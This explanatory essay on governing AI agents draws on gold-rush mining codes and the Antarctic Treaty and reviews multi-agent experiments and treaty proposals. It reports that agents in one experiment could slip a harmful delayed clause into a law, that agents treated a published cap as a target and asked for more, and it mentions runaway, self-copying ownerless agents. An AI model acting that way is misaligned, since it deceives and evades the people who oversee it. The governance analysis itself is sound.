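The economist John Umbeck asked when people without a government will agree on property instead of fighting over it. Part of his answer is that crowding wastes the value of the land. Suppose each miner on a stretch of river earns $26 a day minus $1 for every miner there, and can earn $6 a day elsewhere. People keep arriving until twenty miners each earn $6, so nobody is better off than they would be without the gold. If only ten could work there, each would earn $16 and the other ten would still earn $6 elsewhere, so keeping ten miners out is worth $100 a day in total.

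Miners must also spend time negotiating and guarding claims. Umbeck assumed that these costs rise with the value of the land, but more slowly than the value itself. If so, people will leave poor land open to all and divide up land that becomes valuable enough.

The timing fits. Umbeck found no agreement from 1848 that gave one person the sole right to a piece of gold land. Instead, small groups, typically two to four men, worked a cradle, a box they rocked to wash gold out of dirt, and split the gold evenly. Anyone who found a nugget heavier than half an ounce kept it, probably because it would have been easy to hide. Individual claims spread in 1849, when the crowds arrived.

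Umbeck also collected nearly 200 codes and found that miners had settled every one by majority vote. He reasoned that if miners were about equally good with guns, the larger side would have won a fight anyway. The rights in the codes were evidently valuable, because some claims sold for thousands of dollars. After the federal government offered miners full title in 1866, they took out only four patents by the following year, and gold output barely changed.

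Umbeck took the argument about force further in a 1981 book. A miner could spend an hour either digging or fighting for more ground, and would fight only until the extra ground was no longer worth the lost digging. The miners could foresee how fighting would divide the ground, so they wrote that division into the codes and skipped the fighting. On this theory, the duty to work a claim kept enough men in the district to defend it.

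McDowell (2012), in *Gold Rushes Are All the Same*, reviews the objections to Umbeck's account. Richard Zerbe and Leigh Anderson pointed out in 2001 that Americans hardly ever fought each other over claims, and that the miners themselves said the rules gave everyone an equal chance and kept capitalists from taking over. McDowell adds that a miner who may die in a gunfight cannot simply weigh that risk against hours of digging. Clay and Wright noted that two-thirds of the codes behind Umbeck's book date from after the rush itself.

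These objections seriously weaken the claim that the codes reproduced the outcome of a fight, but they weaken less the simpler claim that people divide a resource when crowding makes dividing it worthwhile. The simpler claim may apply to AI agents competing for computing power or network capacity, but crowding gives them no reason to agree on rules against defrauding outsiders.

### The right to jump a claim

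Umbeck concluded that the codes created private property. Clay and Wright (2004) disagree in *Order Without Law?*, showing that the codes covered the rights of claim-jumpers as much as those of holders, which led to chronic insecurity and litigation. Jumping was the most common way to acquire a claim.

Their explanation is that miners were in a race. Only a few sites were very rich, and most miners worked a claim only until they learned it was poor, then looked for a better one. Anyone mining in the district could usually vote, with or without a claim, so a code that protected early arrivals indefinitely would have struggled to get a majority. The balance between claim holders and newcomers could also shift quickly. A code passed at Gold Mountain in December 1850 let holders leave claims idle until the following April. The next version made them record their claims by October or lose them.

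McDowell compares an early claim to an armchair in a coffee shop. A customer can leave a coat on the chair while fetching another drink, but if he is gone a long time on a busy day, someone will move the coat and sit down. A miner's right to a claim likewise ended when he stopped using it. McDowell finds much the same system in other gold rushes. In the Brazilian Amazon in the 1980s, miners without machinery held claims about five metres square, close to the 15 feet of some early Californian codes, and could lose them by leaving them idle. In Benin in the 1990s, a shaft belonged to its discoverer only while he was working it.

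Since Brazilian and Beninese miners had not learned their rules from American frontier democracy, McDowell concludes that geology explains the system better than culture does. Anyone with a pick could reach surface gold, so money bought little advantage. When the surface gold ran out and mining needed tunnels and heavy machinery, companies took over and many miners worked for wages. AI agents depend on expensive data centres from the start, so their situation is more like the later period than the earlier, egalitarian one.

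McDowell describes disputes ending more peacefully than Clay and Wright do. Her earlier article, *Real Property, Spontaneous Order, and Norms in the Gold Mines* (2004), finds that miners took disputes to arbitrators and accepted their decisions without enforcement. The order lasted because each miner expected the others to stand up for their own claims. The two accounts partly concern different kinds of mining. Miners with small individual claims mostly regulated themselves, as McDowell says, while large projects such as diverting a river led to many lawsuits. If so, the lesson for AI is discouraging, since the most important disputes would be large and involve many parties.

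Some miners also cheated by claiming extra ground for their company in the names of members who did not exist. If anyone asked, they said the missing men were out running errands. The Warren Hill district responded by making partners swear before the recorder that absent members were real. A scheme that gives each agent's owner a vote or an allowance would need a similar check against invented owners.

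The recorders who registered claims could use their position to enrich themselves. Limbaugh (2022), in *Mining Camp Democracy*, studied thousands of records from two camps founded in 1862. In Bannack, Montana, ordinary miners averaged 3.5 claims each and recorders 21. In Boise Basin, Idaho, the averages were 1.5 and 23. Leonard Gridley, a recorder near Bannack, held claims on 113 different veins in one district, though codes commonly allowed a miner one claim per district. He later sold his holdings in New York for $15,000. Recorders decided which rules to enforce and learned of new finds before most other people. Whoever keeps a registry of AI agents would be in much the same position, even if the participants had chosen the registrar.

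### People outside the meeting

The miners' meetings made rules for the people who could attend. What happened to the others who lived on the same land is the strongest reason to doubt this view.

Native peoples such as the Nisenan and the Miwok already lived in the gold country. In 1848 many of them mined too, though Umbeck reports that traders weighed their gold with a false, heavier weight called the "digger ounce". American miners soon drove them out. The historian Benjamin Madley estimates in *An American Genocide* (2016) that non-Native people killed roughly 9,500 to 16,000 Native Californians between 1846 and 1873. The killers included miners, vigilantes, soldiers and state-paid militias. Disease, hunger and forced labour killed many more, and the Native population fell from perhaps 150,000 to about 30,000. Umbeck treats the gold fields as land to which nobody had exclusive rights.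 Of this violence, he mentions only that the state compensated miners for defending themselves against Indians.

American miners also expelled Mexicans, Chileans and other Spanish speakers, many of them more experienced miners. In April 1850 the state legislature imposed a tax of $20 a month on foreign miners, and thousands of Mexicans left the southern mines. Merchants who had lost their customers protested, and the legislature repealed the tax in 1851. In 1852 it imposed a new tax of $3 a month, which fell mainly on Chinese miners. Groups of Americans also drove the Chinese from many camps, and individuals stole their claims. After 1854 a Chinese miner could not testify against a white thief, because the California Supreme Court had ruled such testimony inadmissible.

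McDowell calls these expulsions an aberration in a system otherwise open to everyone. That seems too generous, since McDowell also reports that one ethnic group often shuts out others in gold rushes around the world. At Mount Kare in Papua New Guinea in 1988, for example, the two dominant groups tolerated other highlanders only on holes that local miners had abandoned. The custom that protects members does not stop them from using force together against outsiders. As in Hadfield and Weingast's model, the rule-makers had little reason to protect people whose help they did not need.

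Farmers were outsiders of another kind. From the 1850s, mining companies used jets of water to wash away whole hillsides. The debris raised the riverbeds, causing floods on farms and in towns in the Sacramento Valley. No miners' meeting had a reason to stop this, because the damage was downstream. In January 1884 a federal judge, Lorenzo Sawyer, ruled for Edwards Woodruff, who owned property in and around Marysville, and permanently forbade the North Bloomfield company and others to dump debris in the rivers. The ruling came about thirty years after this kind of mining began, from a court the miners did not control. The victims of a fraud by AI agents would likewise be outside the group that made the agents' rules.

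### From camp rules to federal law

The miners' rules soon had the state's backing. In 1851 California's Civil Practice Act required courts to admit miners' customs as evidence and to decide mining cases by them, unless they conflicted with state law or the constitution. A miner with a good claim under the local code could now ask a judge to uphold it, even though the miner was still a trespasser under federal law.

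Several plans to lease or sell the gold lands failed in Congress. In 1866 Congress accepted what the miners had done, in an act whose title mentioned only rights of way for ditch and canal owners. The act opened public mineral land to citizens and people who had declared they would become citizens. A miner could file a claim that complied with local custom and, if nobody filed a competing claim within 90 days, buy the land for $5 an acre.

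An 1870 law covered surface deposits, and the General Mining Act of 1872 replaced much of this patchwork. The 1872 act allowed claims of up to 1,500 feet along a vein and required $100 worth of work on each claim every year, a requirement descended from the five-day rule at Jackass Gulch. Miners could still make local rules that did not conflict with federal or state law. The act remains in force, though most claim holders now pay an annual fee instead of doing the work.

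Supporters of the third view can fairly call this a success because the participants' rules filled a gap and then became national law. But the rules Congress adopted also favored the miners. Clay and Wright note that the laws ended hopes of substantial public revenue from minerals on federal land. The government still collects no royalty on gold mined under them. If AI companies and their agents write the first rules, those rules may be similarly hard for later legislatures to change.

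### Experiments with groups of AI agents

Human groups can manage a shared resource well if they make their own rules. In experiments by the political scientist Elinor Ostrom and colleagues, summarised by Ruan and Zhang, people who could not communicate achieved 37% of the possible return, while groups that could talk repeatedly and set their own penalties achieved 97 to 100%. Dante's 2025 replication with five AI agents also reached 100% with agreements and sanctions. But the agents failed when they could only talk, although talking alone had helped people a good deal.

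Rehm tested whether agents could write such rules themselves. Five agents share a lake, and each needs seven fish a round for twelve rounds. After each catch, the remaining fish double, up to the lake's capacity. With a capacity of 100, the agents can take the 35 fish they need each round indefinitely. After fishing, they discuss rules, and any agent may propose a law written as a short computer program. Software tests it, the agents vote, and a law that wins a majority applies automatically from then on. A law can cap catches, redistribute savings, impose penalties or remove a member.

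Rehm ran the game 40 times with lawmaking and 40 times without, using eight models. When fish were plentiful, 75% of groups with lawmaking lasted all twelve rounds without anyone starving, compared with 52.5% of groups without it. The difference is encouraging, but it is no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrects for making six comparisons.

Lawmaking did not help much when the lake's capacity gradually fell to 56. At that size, a catch of 35 leaves 21 fish, which double to 42, and another catch of 35 leaves seven. A group could avoid starvation by removing a member early, but only one of the 40 groups with lawmaking avoided it. The agents often proposed exile but almost never passed it when the ballot showed who would be removed. In a controlled test, the same exile law won 8% of votes when the preview named its immediate victim and 55% when the removal would happen only in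 a later crisis. Showing voters the full program did not close the gap. An agent that drafts laws could exploit this by writing a harmful clause that takes effect only under a condition that has not yet occurred.

A reserve of 100 fish worked much better. Eleven of 40 groups survived the shrinking lake, ten of them with all five members, because the agents voted to share the reserve. Letting the models reason at length before deciding also saved eleven groups, but all of those groups had removed members. The models included small ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, and the best models of late 2026 may well do better. The agents also could not copy themselves or leave with the catch, as real autonomous AIs might.

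Publishing a limit can also lead agents to ask for more. In *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026), four agents shared 100 units of computing power, and software capped each request at 30. When the agents knew the cap, some models treated it as a target, even for tasks that needed less. A code that sets a maximum claim, as all 52 mining codes did, might therefore lead some agents to ask for more than they otherwise would.

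Rules also need agents that respond to penalties, and here the results are worse. The company Emergence AI built a simulated town in which agents could vote, make laws and report crimes, but nothing happened after a report. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) describes outcomes that ranged from stable government by discussion to the death of everyone in the town, depending on the model. All ten agents running on Grok 4.1 Fast died within four days.

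Hyland-Wood and colleagues rebuilt the town with Grok agents and added sanctions. In one of their studies, the sanctioned agent reoffended within about an hour of game time after half of the sanctions. But one agent, whose prompt had encouraged it to offend, received 54 of the 57 sanctions, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary agents. Another finding is more relevant to self-government. When a dishonest organisation ran the town's records and let its own agents' crimes through, the other agents could have proposed removing them, but none did. Two of the three researchers designed the record-keeping protocol that the paper tests, but they registered their plans in advance and published their data.

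Other experiments suggest that cooperation depends heavily on which model the agents use. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) found systematic differences in how altruistically and cooperatively models shared a resource. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), agents decided how much to contribute to a common fund and could pay to punish others. Most models initially contributed about as much as people do. Punishment raises contributions in human groups, but it lowered them in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison. A code that relied on agents to punish each other could therefore make some groups less cooperative, and its authors would have to test it again whenever a new model joined.

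## Fourth view: ban a few acts and let rivals inspect, as the Antarctic Treaty does

The miners' codes protected the people who could vote on them, and codes written by AI companies or their agents would probably do the same. The fourth view returns rule-making to governments, but only for a handful of dangerous acts. The few states that can build the most capable AI would ban those acts in a short treaty and let each other's inspectors check compliance.

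Rival governments would leave their larger disputes unsettled. The United States and China disagree about who may buy advanced chips. Governments also disagree about whether companies should publish their models' weights and whether anyone should slow AI development. Negotiators who had to resolve all this first might never finish, but rivals who agree on little else may still share a few fears. Twelve governments took this approach to Antarctica in 1959, during the Cold War. Scholars of the Antarctic Treaty rarely mention AI, so applying its lessons to AI is an inference.

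### Red lines, the Paris Call and the Manchester Compact

People who want such a treaty for AI call the banned acts red lines. In March 2024 a group of Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing and proposed five. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, which would rule out ownerless agents that copy themselves. The others concerned AI that seeks power, helps to build weapons of mass destruction, carries out serious cyberattacks, or misleads its makers about whether it could do any of these things. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including several Nobel laureates, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, asking governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026. Governments had not reached one by early December.

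Governments and AI companies had agreed to define red lines at a summit in Paris in February 2025, according to TVC News, but the summit produced none. Britain refused to sign the summit's declaration, partly because the text lacked practical clarity. The United States and China do share one statement of this kind, made in November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country can inspect the other's command systems to check that humans do keep control.

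The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November 2026, is broader. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine signatory states, including France, Britain, Canada and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) gives a slightly different list and notes that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

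Developers who signed promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks. They also promise to support independent testing "where appropriate" and to build ways to shut down "model operations within their control", even during training and internal use. Governments promise whistleblowers a confidential channel. All signatories say they will share warnings of serious incidents and explore whether a standing mechanism for cooperation would help.

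The shutdown promise would have covered OpenAI's agents in July 2026, but OpenAI was able and willing to stop those anyway. The promise doesn't cover an ownerless agent, which by definition is outside its developer's control. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Call lacks enforcement power, which seems fair, since it sets no shared limit on risk and gives no signatory the right to inspect another.

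Britain hopes for a wider agreement through the G20, the group of large economies that it will chair in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails for a "Manchester Compact":

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
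- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The Compact is only a plan, so it binds nobody, and even G20 declarations are only political promises. The Compact's main advantage over the Paris Call is that the United States and China both belong to the G20.

The first guardrail also describes a result that nobody yet knows how to guarantee. Britain's AI Security Institute has said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A government can more easily keep a promise not to do something, especially if outsiders would recognise a breach.

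### A treaty of fourteen articles

The Antarctic Treaty's main promises are of that kind. Article I of the official text, *The Antarctic Treaty* (United Nations, 1961), reserves Antarctica for peaceful purposes and prohibits "any measures of a military nature", such as bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests, although soldiers may help with research. Article V prohibits nuclear explosions and the disposal of radioactive waste. The treaty applies everywhere south of latitude 60°S.

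Article V has burdened at least one powerful member. The US Navy ran a small nuclear reactor at McMurdo station from 1962 to 1972, which the treaty allowed. After closing it, the Navy shipped the reactor and thousands of tons of contaminated soil and rock home.

The hardest dispute was about ownership. Seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica, and the British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlapped. In 1952 Argentine sailors fired a machine gun over the heads of a British party landing at Hope Bay. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of the claims and reserved the right to make their own.

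Article IV leaves all of these positions as they were. A state that signs does not give up its claim, weaken its basis for making one, or accept anyone else's. While the treaty is in force, no state may make a new claim or enlarge an old one, and nothing anyone does in Antarctica counts for or against a claim.

The last provision is the cleverest because it changes states' incentives. Before 1959 a government could strengthen its claim to disputed ground by building a hut or a post office there, but afterwards a new building no longer helped its case. An AI treaty could similarly provide that admitting inspectors to a data centre concedes nothing about export controls or open weights. Freezing the competition itself would be harder, because an AI company that stands still for one year falls behind, whereas a territorial claim can keep its value through sixty years of waiting.

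Article VII lets the consultative parties, the members entitled to take part in decisions, send inspectors anywhere in Antarctica at any time. Every station must be open to them, as must every ship or aircraft loading or unloading there, and they may also inspect from the air. Every member must also give advance notice of its expeditions, its stations and any military personnel or equipment it sends. Under Article VIII, only the inspectors' own country has jurisdiction over what they do on the job, so a host can't obstruct them by arresting them.

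Under Article IX, the consultative parties meet regularly, and a measure takes effect only when every party entitled to attend the meeting has approved it. The twelve original members have permanent seats. A country that joined later has a seat only while it does substantial research in Antarctica, for example by running a station. A similar rule for AI would give votes to countries with large AI projects but not to most of the countries those projects might harm.

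The treaty ran for more than four decades without a permanent office, and host governments organised the meetings. The members set up a secretariat in Buenos Aires only in 2004, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2013). They had wanted one for years, but Britain long refused to let Argentina host it. The treaty still has no administrative body to oversee how members carry it out, according to NTI's *Antarctic Treaty*.

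| Function | Antarctic Treaty | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Members announce their stations and expeditions | None |
| Rule of conduct | No military measures, nuclear explosions or disposal of radioactive waste | Disclose risks; be able to shut down models within the developer's control |
| Classification of violations | Each member judges for itself | Signatories see value in aligning how they classify incidents |
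| Detection | Any consultative party may inspect | Developers report; outsiders test "where appropriate" |
| Sanction | None | None |
| Dispute settlement | Negotiation, or the International Court of Justice if all sides consent | None |
| Amendment | Consultative parties, unanimously | None |

### What the inspectors have found

New Zealand carried out the first inspection in 1963, at two American stations. The next year the United States inspected several countries' stations, including two Soviet ones. CSIS's *Antarctic Monitoring Tools in Action*, written by an official who led a later American inspection, gives the secretariat's count of 60 inspections by early 2024. The United States had carried out 17, more than any other country. One inspection can cover many sites, and Britain's eight covered 138, so counts of individual visits run into the hundreds.

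Inspectors have mostly found that members keep the treaty. In 2020 American inspectors visited South Korean, Italian and Chinese stations on the Ross Sea with about 36 hours' notice. They found no weapons, explosives or military equipment. The Italian and South Korean stations had military personnel, which Article I permits for peaceful work. Australian inspectors also reported a high level of compliance that year, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *Australia conducts Antarctic Treaty inspections*. Their visit to Molodezhnaya, once the largest Soviet station, was the first ground inspection there since 1983.

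Some of the findings have been embarrassing. Daily Maverick (2024) reported that in February 2024 French inspectors found 3,000 rusted fuel drums at Wilkes, an abandoned station under Australian control. People had seen some of the drums floating at sea.

Inspectors can publish what they find but cannot order anyone to fix it. In 2020 the American team urged China to complete an environmental evaluation of its new station, and China did so in October 2021. Publicity may have helped, though China may have intended to finish anyway.

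Inspection coverage is patchy. Press and McGee (2026), in *Transparency and the Importance of Mutual Assurance in the Antarctic Treaty System*, explain that inspections need costly ships and aircraft and depend on the weather, and that some facilities have never been inspected. Russia's Soyuz station was first inspected in 2010, according to the Australian Antarctic Program. Countries also tend to inspect where they have an interest. Argentina and Chile have inspected only in the areas they claim.

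Members are worse at reporting on themselves. CSIS found that, as of the 2023 meeting, only 10 of the 29 consultative parties had filed an annual report in each of the previous ten years, and hardly any had ever reported their plans for military personnel and equipment. Self-reporting failed much more badly in whaling, where Soviet fleets falsified their catch reports for decades. The Antarctic arrangement is stronger than a promise because it gives the consultative parties the right to inspect one another.

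Inspection works best for things that have only one use. *Failing to learn from inspections*, an editorial from 2015, recalls that the treaty's negotiators mainly wanted to stop the Americans and the Soviets from installing ballistic missiles in Antarctica. An inspector can recognise a missile, but a satellite dish that sends home weather data could also serve a navy, and critics cited by Press and McGee doubt that inspectors could detect such dual use. AI raises the same difficulty, because the same processors can run a climate model or a banned self-copying experiment.

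### Why twelve governments could agree

The negotiators were few and already knew each other's work. Twelve countries had done Antarctic research during the International Geophysical Year, a scientific programme of 1957–58. The United States invited the other eleven to talks in May 1958, and they signed the treaty nineteen months later.

They also gave up little by signing. The United States feared that the Soviet Union might put nuclear weapons in Antarctica, but it did not want limits there to set a precedent for limits it might oppose elsewhere (Musto 2019, *Antarctic Arms Control at 60*). The continent's isolation made that seem unlikely. No country had militarised Antarctica, so none had to dismantle anything, and nobody could mine it at a profit. Few governments could break the rules, because reaching the continent took ships, aircraft and a long supply line.

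The most encouraging part of the comparison with AI is how few governments would be needed. Most of the strongest models come from American and Chinese companies, so two governments could cover most of the largest training projects, though not everyone who can run a model once its weights are public.

The large, immediate profits and military advantages that companies and governments expect from more capable AI are a major obstacle to any ban on building it, but a much smaller obstacle to narrower bans. A company earns nothing from an agent that has stopped taking its orders, and a government that releases a self-copying agent may itself be harmed by it. By banning the release of ownerless agents, states would therefore give up about as little as they did by banning nuclear tests in Antarctica. The people Ball met who intend to release such agents would not be parties to the treaty, so each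 government would have to police its own people.

Training the largest models, like reaching Antarctica, is expensive, and it takes big, conspicuous data centres. An agent, however, can run cheaply on a rented server. A treaty like Antarctica's could therefore do more to control how developers create dangerous models than to stop copies already in circulation.

Inspection would also be harder to agree on. Antarctic stations held few secrets, but a leading data centre holds its customers' private data and model weights worth stealing, so its owner has good reason to keep a rival state's inspectors out.

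Press and McGee credit the Antarctic Treaty with preparing the way for inspections under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. But Musto shows that negotiators weakened the model when they applied it to outer space and the seabed. For outer space, the Americans wanted the same unrestricted access as in Antarctica, but the Soviets insisted on reciprocal visits approved in advance. For the seabed, the Soviets wanted to ban all military activity, but the Americans accepted only a ban on nuclear weapons, which they said would be easier to enforce.

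Musto is also doubtful about extending the model to the Arctic, where Russia and the United States have territory and their nuclear submarines have patrolled for decades. AI looks more like the Arctic than the Antarctic, because most of it runs on the main rivals' territory and their armed forces already use it.

Supporters could still argue for starting small and learning by doing. Herman Phleger, the chief American negotiator in 1959, told the Senate that Antarctic inspections would provide useful experience for wider disarmament. He was probably right, but the missile treaty came 28 years after the Antarctic one, and an AI agreement would need its second stage much sooner.

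### What one objector can stop

The consensus rule has sometimes protected Antarctica. Between 1982 and 1988 the consultative parties negotiated a convention that would have allowed mining under strict controls. It could not enter into force without the countries that claimed territory, and in 1989 Australia and France refused to go ahead. The parties abandoned it and in 1991 signed the Madrid Protocol, which prohibits all mineral activity except scientific research. The parties had already agreed not to mine during the talks, so the two refusals kept the continent closed to mining while the others came to accept a ban.

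Elsewhere the need for consensus has prevented action. In 2005 the parties adopted a liability annex to the Protocol, under which operators who caused an environmental emergency and failed to respond promptly would have to pay for a response. The annex needs the approval of every country that was a consultative party at the time, and it is still not in force (van Elteren, 2026, *Decisions at the end of the world*). This suggests that liability for AI agents may be hard to settle by treaty.

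A separate body, the Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources, regulates fishing in the Southern Ocean, also by consensus. In 2016 it agreed to a large reserve in the Ross Sea after Russia and China dropped their objections, and the other members accepted that most of the protection would end after 35 years. It has created no reserve since, and this year's failure was the tenth in a row (Heath 2026, *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica*). This year's meeting also left the fishing rules unrevised, although pressure to catch more krill is growing (Heilprin 2026, *Antarctic protection talks fail for 10th year amid krill fishing dispute*). China and Russia did most of the blocking. China now seems to have proposed a reserve of its own, according to Walters (2026, *China’s Antarctic marine protected area has a Soviet name*).

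The krill rules show why it matters what happens to a rule when members cannot agree. For years, one measure spread the catch over four zones so that boats would not take it all from the same feeding grounds. It lapsed in 2024 because it had an expiry date and members could not agree to renew it. The mining ban has no expiry date, so a single objector can keep it in force. Red lines for AI adopted under a consensus rule should therefore be permanent, although a permanent rule is also hard to correct if it is badly written.

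Members also use the veto at the treaty's own meetings. In Hiroshima in 2026, China, backed by Russia, blocked a proposal to list the emperor penguin as a specially protected species, although Van Elteren reports that support for the listing was overwhelming.

### Counting six decades of decisions

These cases could be unusual, since blocked proposals get more news coverage than routine agreements. Van Elteren's study covers the whole record from 1961 to 2025, linking 793 formal decisions, or instruments, to the 6,368 papers that members and observers submitted. Language models did much of the reading, without independent human validation. A separate rule-based method found 92% of the same links between decisions and the earlier ones they changed or retired.

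Since 1995 the meetings have adopted three kinds of instrument. A Measure binds members once their governments approve it, a Decision deals with the meeting's own business, and a Resolution is only a recommendation. Of the 279 Measures, 97% concern specific sites, such as a protected area or a historic hut. The meetings have adopted no Measure of wider scope since 2015.

Members do revisit the rules for protected areas. The Madrid Protocol requires them to begin reviewing each area's management plan at least every five years. In a sample of 84 Measures containing such plans, a later meeting first acted on 54% after five years and on another 12% after six. Most Decisions and Resolutions, which have no such timetable, went more than twelve years without change. Management plans can also take effect by tacit approval, where silence counts as consent, whereas the liability annex cannot take effect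 until each government acts. An AI treaty could use tacit approval and fixed reviews for technical matters, such as which tests inspectors run.

The Antarctic record gives supporters of the Paris Call little reason to hope that its promises will become law. Van Elteren found no case since 1995 in which a Measure directly turned a Resolution into a binding rule, though Resolutions may have influenced Measures in ways that left no formal trace.

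The study also classifies what happened to 1,595 working papers, the main way to propose something:

| Outcome | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The meeting adopted an instrument | 522 | 32.7% |
| It agreed without adopting one | 425 | 26.6% |
| It referred or deferred the paper | 286 | 17.9% |
| It noted the paper | 193 | 12.1% |
| It recorded that members did not agree | 41 | 2.6% |
| Withdrawn, unclear or missing from the report | 128 | 8.0% |

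The 2.6% includes only papers for which the official report records that the meeting as a whole failed to agree. Van Elteren warns against treating it as the share of proposals that somebody vetoed. Official reports often leave out objections and private bargaining, and one country's objection could lead the meeting to defer a paper or merely note it. If every deferred paper concealed a veto, the share would be about a fifth. Even that figure would leave out the proposals that nobody submitted because they knew who would object.

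### The case for keeping the veto

A state has little reason to leave a treaty if the other members cannot outvote it. If the Hiroshima meeting had protected the emperor penguin by majority vote, China could have ignored the decision or eventually left the treaty, and the other members could not have stopped it. If China had left, they would have lost the right to inspect its five stations, and that right is probably worth more to them than protecting the penguin.

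The record gives this argument some support. No state has left the Antarctic Treaty. Britain and Argentina stayed in while they fought over the Falkland Islands in 1982. The Hiroshima meeting that failed to protect the penguin still created two new protected areas. Van Elteren suggests that handling issues separately may help cooperation survive disagreements, but cautions that one case cannot prove it.

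A treaty can also keep its members by requiring little of them, a trade-off that the economist Scott Barrett has modelled. Few countries were trying to do what the Antarctic Treaty prohibits, and delay is less harmful there than it would be for AI. A ten-year delay in creating a marine reserve does real damage, but if an AI treaty took ten years to add a red line, it would apply to systems long out of use.

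The treaty's inspection rights avoid this problem. Under Article IX, members may use them whether or not the meetings have agreed on anything else. China can block a proposal about penguins, but it cannot stop Australia from inspecting a Chinese station. An AI treaty could copy this by giving each party its own right to inspect. However, an inspector who found a violation would report it to a meeting where the violator had a veto.

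## Fifth view: minimal institutions are too weak and a full authority is needed

Antarctic inspectors can publicise a violation but cannot stop it. On the fifth view, AI needs an organisation that can license dangerous work before it starts, inspect it, and shut it down without the violator's consent. The closest thing governments have built for an area beyond national jurisdiction is the International Seabed Authority, which had a full set of organs but almost no mining rules when it opened in 1994.

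### The case for acting first

The other four views leave room to learn from mistakes. European governments began joint port inspections after the *Amoco Cadiz* oil spill, and a judge stopped Californian mining companies from washing away hillsides only after some thirty years of floods. Supporters of a full authority fear that the first large AI failure may leave nobody to learn from it. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, an essay calling for a legal halt to the growth of AI capabilities, argues that the line should be "drawn sharply and conservatively" because nobody knows how much further developers can go before a disaster.

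Collective sanctions would not deter an AI system that no longer needed to trade with anyone. Liability also fails, because no company could pay for a global catastrophe.

Delay is dangerous too. Suppose, for illustration, that uncontrolled development carries a 1% chance each year of an irreversible failure. Over thirty years, about as long as the seabed authority has gone without a mining code, the chance of such a failure is roughly 26%. On this view, the authority therefore needs to be fast as well as strong.

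The strength of this argument depends on whether smaller failures would come first. The July 2026 incident with OpenAI's runaway agents served as a warning and left time to respond. If most failures are like that, a modest institution can improve in response to them. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a much stronger claim, that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would be "global suicide" for whoever built it. The case for licensing does not depend on that claim. Someone who put the chance of an irreversible disaster at a few per cent could still want licences to be required in advance, but would also have to weigh the medicines and other benefits that a licensing body delayed.

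### Proposals for an AI authority

Most designs for such a body come from nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on it. The most ambitious precedent is the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in 1946. Under it, an international organisation would have controlled the raw materials for atomic bombs and held a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. The United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, and one work in the review concludes that Moscow saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The same work predicts that rivals will distrust any AI plan that does the same.

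The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, is a weaker body. It inspects nuclear material in countries that have accepted inspection and can report violations to the UN Security Council, but it does not own the material. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders suggested a similar agency for AI. "Chips for Peace", a 2024 proposal by Cullen O'Keefe that Hatz also covers, would start with a group of countries rather than an agency. Members would regulate their own most advanced AI, share the benefits widely, and deny chips and other essential inputs to countries that stayed out.

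*Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* goes almost as far as the Baruch Plan. It summarises a draft treaty that would gather the specialised chips used to train and run large AIs in a limited number of data centres, which could operate only under international supervision. A detailed design that Aaron Scher and colleagues published in 2025 would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, well below what the leading models of 2023 needed, and require monitoring of clusters more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

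This would fix the main weakness of a registry, that a banned agent may find one host willing to serve it. If every large cluster were supervised, an ownerless agent built on a large model would have almost nowhere to run. But smaller models could still run on ordinary computers, and governments would first have to find the chips people already own. The supervisors would also gain great power over which companies and countries could use AI, so states have good reason to ask how they could later withdraw.

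### When the controls should end

Finke (2026) takes up that question in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have agreed to cap the computing power anyone may use to train an AI, and that no party can switch off another's data centres. A state would then comply mainly to protect its reputation. Finke looks for conditions under which the parties should raise the cap, and grades each type of condition on whether it tracks the real danger, how easily the parties could verify it, how much freedom it leaves them, and how well it has worked in earlier treaties.

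| Finke's possible condition | Tracks the danger | Easy to verify | Leaves states free | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None; the cap stays | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
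| Progress in safety research and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that the parties specify later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

Progress in preparedness tracks the danger best, but nobody yet knows how to measure it. A panel of experts could judge, though governments might not accept its verdict. An absence of incidents is easy to check, but it is weak evidence of what more powerful systems would do, and someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause incidents on purpose.

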